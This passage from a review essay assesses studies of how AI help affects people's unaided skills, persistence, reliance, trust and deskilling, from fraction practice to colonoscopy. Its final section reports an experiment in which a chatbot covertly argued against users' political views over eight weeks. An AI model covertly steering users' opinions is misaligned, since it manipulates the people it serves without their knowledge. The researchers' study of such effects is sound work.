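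Other experiments with AI access have found no loss in learning, or even a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 people and a supervised test. Access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another study, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved participants' essays without detectably changing how much they learned.

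### Effort that people withhold

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied effort by letting people skip problems. Across three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people to practise with or without GPT-5. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution at once. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. The table shows the results on the unaided problems.

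| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to ensure that participants could do basic fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore kept weak participants like those removed from the other group.

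In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy fraction problems alone, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples during practice and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the remaining 3-point gap in skipping could be.

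Because Liu and colleagues marked skipped problems as wrong, some of the gap reflects people who didn't try. In the second experiment, people who had used AI skipped 10 percent of the test problems and got about 19 percent wrong. The others skipped 7 percent and got about 16 percent wrong. Skipping therefore accounts for about half of the 6-point gap, and about half of the gap in the first experiment.

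Participants had little reason to persist, since they knew their pay didn't depend on right answers. Someone who has just watched an AI solve 11 problems in seconds may find the next one tedious without having forgotten how to do it. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. *When AI performs, what remains?* cautions more generally that a drop in performance right after the AI is removed may reflect motivation or adjustment to the new conditions. Paying people for right answers, or testing them a day later, would have helped separate these possibilities from a loss of skill.

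Missed practice probably explains some of the wrong answers. In the second experiment, the people without AI had just worked through 11 problems themselves and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three test problems repeated a practice problem, which should have favoured anyone who had worked it out the first time.

### Skills that decay

People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so experiments this short can't show that a skill has decayed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for four weeks. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed all three sessions, held two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that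 tried to persuade them of the right answer, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone.

The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that no group went through the same sessions without AI, so the decline may have had nothing to do with the chatbot. For example, participants may have grown bored with the task, or the later items may have been harder.

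Participants made the first judgments of each session before that day's conversations and two weeks after the previous ones. Accuracy on these items fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. A decayed skill should be just as weak at the start of a session as at the end. A larger drop straight after the conversations suggests a short-lived effect, such as a habit of waiting for the chatbot to do the checking, or fatigue. Fatigue would also have lowered scores at the end of the first session, so it could explain the decline only if it grew from one session to the next.

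This evidence is weak. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, by a rough calculation from the published statistics. The results are therefore compatible with a temporary effect, a lasting one or a mixture of both.

Almost all of the decline came from fake items. In the fitted trends, accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items over four weeks and by about 3 points on real ones. If participants had only become more inclined to call items real, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

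*Beyond AI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some benefits lasted in a smaller study. Its 31 participants judged the credibility of social media posts about climate, first alone, then with help from a language model, and then alone again. They became more sceptical with the model's help and stayed cautious without it, and the researchers' analysis found some lasting improvement in their reasoning. But more scepticism doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, since a person who doubts every post will also reject the true ones. The improvement in reasoning may also have come from practice, since participants were doing the task for the third time.

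These experiments don't establish that people lose skills they already had. Testing that requires studying people with well-established skills, such as experienced doctors, who use AI for much longer.

### Asking for hints and asking for answers

Bastani and colleagues' trial of GPT Tutor is the best evidence that a particular kind of AI help can protect independent accuracy, because it was randomised. In most other studies, people chose how to use the AI. However, the trial tested hints and correct solutions together, in one subject at one school.

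After the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had mainly used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the AI, but this may reflect who chose to ask for hints rather than any protection from asking. The last two rows of the table compare people who ignored the AI with people who never had it. Both groups practised unaided, yet the solve rate was 12 points higher among those who ignored the AI, so using it can't explain the difference. People who turn down available answers are probably keener on the task or better at it, and a similar difference between people could account for the whole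 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. All the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but those problems are a poor measure of persistence or skill on harder ones.

The same pattern appears in different tasks. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who engaged with the AI's help learned more than those who delegated the work to it. These people also chose how to use the AI.

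*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined what people typed to an AI. In one study, 111 people finished a game of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, while chatting with an AI coach that knew the best move. They then finished two similar games alone. Another 100 people played all three games without AI. In the first game, people with the coach ended with about 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 without it. In the two later games, the groups differed by 0.25 discs per game, which could be chance, so the coach caused no detectable harm on average.

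People who often explained their thinking to the coach tended to do better in the later games (a correlation of 0.36), and people who often asked it for a move tended to do worse (−0.22). In the first game, while the coach was still available, asking for moves correlated with a better score (0.38), and explaining one's thinking was unrelated to the score. A user who judges a way of working by its immediate results would therefore favour asking for moves, even though it was associated with worse performance later.

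Li and colleagues partly accounted for earlier ability. Thinking aloud was unrelated to whether a person's first unaided move was the best one, how confident they were in it, or how skilled they said they were. But someone who enjoys puzzles might both think aloud more and play better, and these measures could easily miss that. The researchers also reworded real messages and sent them to the AI again. Turning a message into a request for the next move made the AI more likely to give a direct answer. So users can change the kind of help they get, but the researchers didn't test whether doing so makes anyone play better alone.

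Evidence about the effect of what the AI says is weaker still. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary of the fake-news study, reports that people did better alone after conversations in which the AI asked focused questions, and worse when it gave the answer away. Rani and colleagues sorted the conversations by 21 such strategies. Asking guided questions had a correlation of 0.29 with later accuracy on fake items (p = 0.047), but with 21 strategies tested, at least one result this strong is likely by chance.

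### Heavy and light users

Using AI less might also protect people's skills, since it leaves them more practice. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tested this with puzzles in which people worked out the order of six objects from a list of clues. They analyzed data from 132 people, who solved puzzles alone for at least 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, and then alone again. The AI was always right, but each request took away a small part of the points for that puzzle. It revealed the position of one object to some participants and of three to others.

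Wu and colleagues matched each AI user with a non-user who had performed similarly in the first phase. In the last phase, the 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles, placed fewer objects correctly than their matches (4.2 compared with 5.0) and took longer per puzzle (116 seconds compared with 78). The 36 light users placed slightly more objects correctly than their matches (5.0 compared with 4.6), though that difference could be due to chance.

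Matching makes this comparison fairer but doesn't show that heavy AI use caused the difference. Two people who did equally well at the start may learn at different speeds, and the slower learner will probably ask for help more often, so heavy use could be a result of slow learning rather than its cause. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), another study with logic puzzles, has the same weakness. People who had asked the AI for help later got 3.42 items right per minute when working alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

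The random assignment in Wu and colleagues' experiment gives a better test of access to AI, and its results are milder. People whose AI revealed three positions did about as well alone afterwards as people who never had AI. Those whose AI revealed only one did somewhat worse, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues think the less informative help interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzles much easier. Heavy users may have learned less than they could have, but most people improved across the whole experiment, and the median score rose from 1.9 to 3.4 correct objects per minute.

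The average for the more informative AI may also combine opposite effects on weaker and stronger participants. Among people who started in the weaker half, those with this AI ended at 2.6 correct objects per minute, compared with 3.4 for those without AI. In the stronger half, the figures were 5.2 and 4.8. The weaker participants asked for help more often and sooner. But each of these groups had only about 20 people, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

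### Whether people notice

Several of these experiments suggest that people who have learned little often don't know it, which matters because those who know can practise more or check their work. In the Turkish school, students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, although their exam marks were 17 percent lower. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it, but they had only matched the textbook group.

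The Othello players made a similar mistake. After the two games without the coach, people who had used it earlier rated their success higher than people who had never had it (2.95 vs. 2.51), although both groups played about equally well. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the weaker participants with the more informative AI were more convinced than the stronger ones that they had found a strategy (4.37 vs. 4.04). Without AI, weaker and stronger participants gave nearly the same rating.

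The students made all these ratings on the day they practiced, before they could learn from later failures. In ordinary life, later failures may correct such beliefs, but someone who never works without the assistant won't have those failures.

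## Studies over weeks, months and years of use

Over months of use, people may get better at judging an assistant, stop noticing its mistakes or adopt its way of thinking. Longer studies can detect these changes, but they usually give weaker evidence about what caused them. Over six months, the AI or the work may change and some participants will drop out, and any of these can look like an effect of experience.

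### Credit ratings over three sessions

In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues report six studies in which people rated companies' credit with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Each study had three sessions. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, describes 30 rounds in which participants made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and decided whether to adjust their own. They also received feedback on how accurate they and the AI had been.

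Over the three sessions, participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's, their average accuracy rose, and they relied more on its advice. They never deferred completely, and most final answers fell between their own first estimate and the AI's. People who got advice from a human showed the same pattern, with slightly stronger egocentric discounting. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants.

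Reliance may have increased partly because the gaps between participants' first estimates and the AI's shrank. When the gaps were large, participants were more likely to revise their estimates but relied less on the AI in relative terms. Their relative reliance would therefore tend to rise as the gaps shrank, even if their opinion of the AI stayed the same. Participants who moved further toward the AI were also more accurate, but this is almost bound to happen when the AI outperforms its users, so it doesn't show that they knew when to follow it.

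People's first estimates can move toward an accurate AI's for two reasons. People who learn the task from feedback get closer to the truth, which also brings them closer to any advisor that is usually accurate. They may also learn to reproduce the AI's way of rating companies, including its mistakes, which makes their estimates less independent.

Suppose a person's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5, and their errors are independent. The table compares two ways the person's typical error could fall to 5.6. In the last row, the person has learned the AI's method well enough that their first estimates fall halfway between the estimates they would once have made and those the AI will give.

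| | Typical error of first estimate | Typical distance from the AI's estimate | Correlation with the AI's errors | Typical error of the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 11.2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| After learning the task from feedback | 5.6 | 7.5 | 0 | 3.7 |
| After learning to imitate the AI | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

In both cases the person becomes more accurate and moves closer to the AI, and both would score the same on an ordinary withdrawal test. But the imitator has added no information, so combining their estimate with the AI's works no better than it did at the start. The imitator is also less likely to notice when the AI is wrong, because their own estimate tends to be wrong in the same direction.

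The credit-rating results could reflect imitation of the AI, real learning, or both. Some real learning seems likely, since the feedback would have exposed the AI's mistakes as well as the participants' own. A more informative test would ask people to rate new companies without advice, including some that the AI is known to overrate or underrate. People who had learned to imitate the AI would tend to repeat its mistakes. Like other withdrawal tests, this one would need a comparison group who had practised on the same companies with the same feedback but had never seen the AI's ratings.

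Participants sometimes also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. This generally made their first estimates less similar to the AI's, but they followed the AI more when its advice was close to the old score. Following it more in those cases is sensible unless the AI had based its advice largely on that score.

### First impressions and long familiarity

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation from Eindhoven University of Technology, combines four experiments with interviews. Two experiments varied the AI's accuracy and explanations in a repeated legal decision task, and a third compared early errors with late ones. In the fourth, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. The researcher controlled the AI's performance, so experiments like these can show that changing it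 caused a change in reliance.

People did not always adjust well to these changes. Some early experiences anchored their behaviour, so they then relied on the AI too much or too little. The dissertation describes this as temporary, which fits the earlier argument that people who keep seeing an advisor's answers can correct a bad first impression.

People also became more tolerant of the AI's errors as they grew familiar with it. Their trust could recover, sometimes when it shouldn't have, although laboratory work had suggested that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

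Some of this tolerance is reasonable. A user who has seen 45 right answers out of 50 and then sees an error should lower their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 90 percent to about 88. After 450 right answers out of 500, one more error should lower it only to 89.8 percent. But the same tolerance is a mistake if an update has made the AI worse.

Trust and reliance were related but changed differently over time. Similarly, participants in Peters and Scharlau's image-classification experiment went back to using the AI's advice while their trust in it remained low.

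The interviews were with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years, far longer than any experiment discussed so far. Interviews can uncover reasons that an experimenter wouldn't think to measure, and the dissertation concludes that social and ethical considerations influenced trust and reliance alongside the AI's performance. The interviews are poor evidence of what years of use caused, because people have to remember how they used to work, and those who gave up on the tool may not be there to interview. A planner who believes they know when to override the tool may be right, but checking this would require a record of the overrides and their outcomes.

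### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The previous experiments on unaided performance were too short to show whether experienced people lose a skill by using AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

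Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

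The clinicians' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, this is the only direct evidence that AI has reduced clinicians' skills.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel,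 which would have helped to test whether they hurried.

Regression to the mean may also have contributed, because an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Regression to the mean could explain why the best performers fell most, but it explains the overall decline only if the first three months were unusually good for the doctors as a whole.

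In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. This is also below the original 28.4 percent, though the difference could be chance. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors' own detection had declined and the AI made up for only part of the decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after the AI is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

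| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Unaided, while using AI on other patients | Unaided, after AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norwegian, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards their rate was still 4 points higher than at the start, but this difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, but the uncertainty range for their rate in the last phase is roughly 23 to 31 percent, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

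Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other patients, and may have become less attentive when it was off. Or the decline may have had nothing to do with AI. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors paid the AI little attention, since it didn't help them find more polyps, and so never came to rely on it.

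In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors had, on average, been taking part for about 17 months longer in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about ordinary improvement in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. In that study, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and the others did not clearly change.

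Neither result settles whether AI causes deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. This could separate the effect of AI from changes in patients and workload. The Polish situation is probably more relevant to people who use an AI assistant at work, because they seldom give it up altogether but sometimes have to work without it.

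### Surveys of willingness to delegate

Surveys can follow far more people than a hospital study, but they mostly record what people say about AI. *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a project on trust in AI and willingness to give it tasks and information, run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute. The project surveyed people in the United States six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, reports that 1,007 people answered the first survey and 434 the last.

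The podcast network WRKdefined summarises results from what appears to be the same survey. Over ten months, people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or share information with it. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, but willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more were more willing to delegate to it.

The summary presents the decline as calibration, meaning that people learned how far to rely on AI. But a decline in willingness to delegate can't show this without evidence of how well the AI would have done the tasks. Someone may stop asking AI to write birthday messages because they want to write them personally, even if the AI writes good ones.

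More than half of the original participants had also dropped out by the last survey. If enthusiastic users left sooner, average willingness could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Ehrhardt's analysis reduces this problem by comparing people with their own average over time. It tests, for example, whether someone who finds AI more useful than usual trusts it more two months later. Stable differences between people, such as temperament, can't explain such a link, but a new model or a widely reported AI failure might, by changing several attitudes at once.

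Other panel studies have similar problems. *From “usefulness” to “dependence”* follows Chinese university students over 18 months and tests whether early trust predicts a later intention to keep using AI. Even if it does, students who expected to need AI may have been more trusting from the start. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) examines problem-solving with AI over six months, with 21 people in the first wave and 36 in the second. At least 15 people in the second wave were new, so a change in the average could reflect the change in participants.

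People may become less willing to delegate to AI without using it less. *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), the institute's account of Ehrhardt's doctoral research, reports that trust, willingness to delegate and actual use are related but distinct. For instance, people often consider AI less trustworthy than human experts but still prefer it in some situations.

People may also become more comfortable with a particular tool while growing warier of AI in general. *DoubleAgents* (2025) tested an AI agent that helps organisers with work such as assigning timeslots and tracking what needs their attention. Participants' average comfort with letting it handle planning rose from roughly 5 out of 7 before they used it to about 6.5 afterwards, and their self-rated reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75. These ratings don't show whether the agent deserved the extra reliance, or whether participants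 would have grown comfortable with any tool they had practised using.

Usage logs directly record behaviour, such as how often people approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. However, a user's approval rate could rise because the agent has improved, the user is giving it easier work or the user has stopped checking. Interruptions are also hard to interpret. Someone who used to approve every step may start letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong, so they interrupt more but check less. Logs would be much better evidence of calibrated reliance if they also recorded which approved actions turned out to be mistakes. To find out what caused a change, a company could randomly assign users to different approval settings.

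### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers can randomly assign people to groups even in studies of everyday use that last for weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this with 3,160 people, split into three groups, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

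Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned persuasive conversations probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations.

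The small covert effect may partly reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, since someone who never raised the subject would have received no covert arguments. The result is therefore good evidence about what happens when a chatbot argues only if one topic comes up, but it doesn't show that users would resist a chatbot's arguments about something they discuss every day.

The effect of an open conversation may also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), one conversation with an AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately afterwards. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 1.9 points were left. If the 21-point effect faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain.

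These results are relevant to opinion drift, a gradual movement of users' views toward those an AI promotes. If covert persuasion continued at the same pace and none of its effect faded, it would move opinion by about 6 or 7 points in a year. If each shift faded as the effect of an open conversation does, the total would be much smaller. Eight weeks is too short to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

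The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy, because whether to support an economic policy depends partly on values and has no agreed correct answer. A shift toward the chatbot's position also doesn't show whether people can recognise its factual errors, how well their confidence matches their accuracy or how well they would solve a problem alone. A similar experiment could test these things by giving people assistants of differing accuracy for several weeks, then asking them questions with known answers, with and without the assistant.
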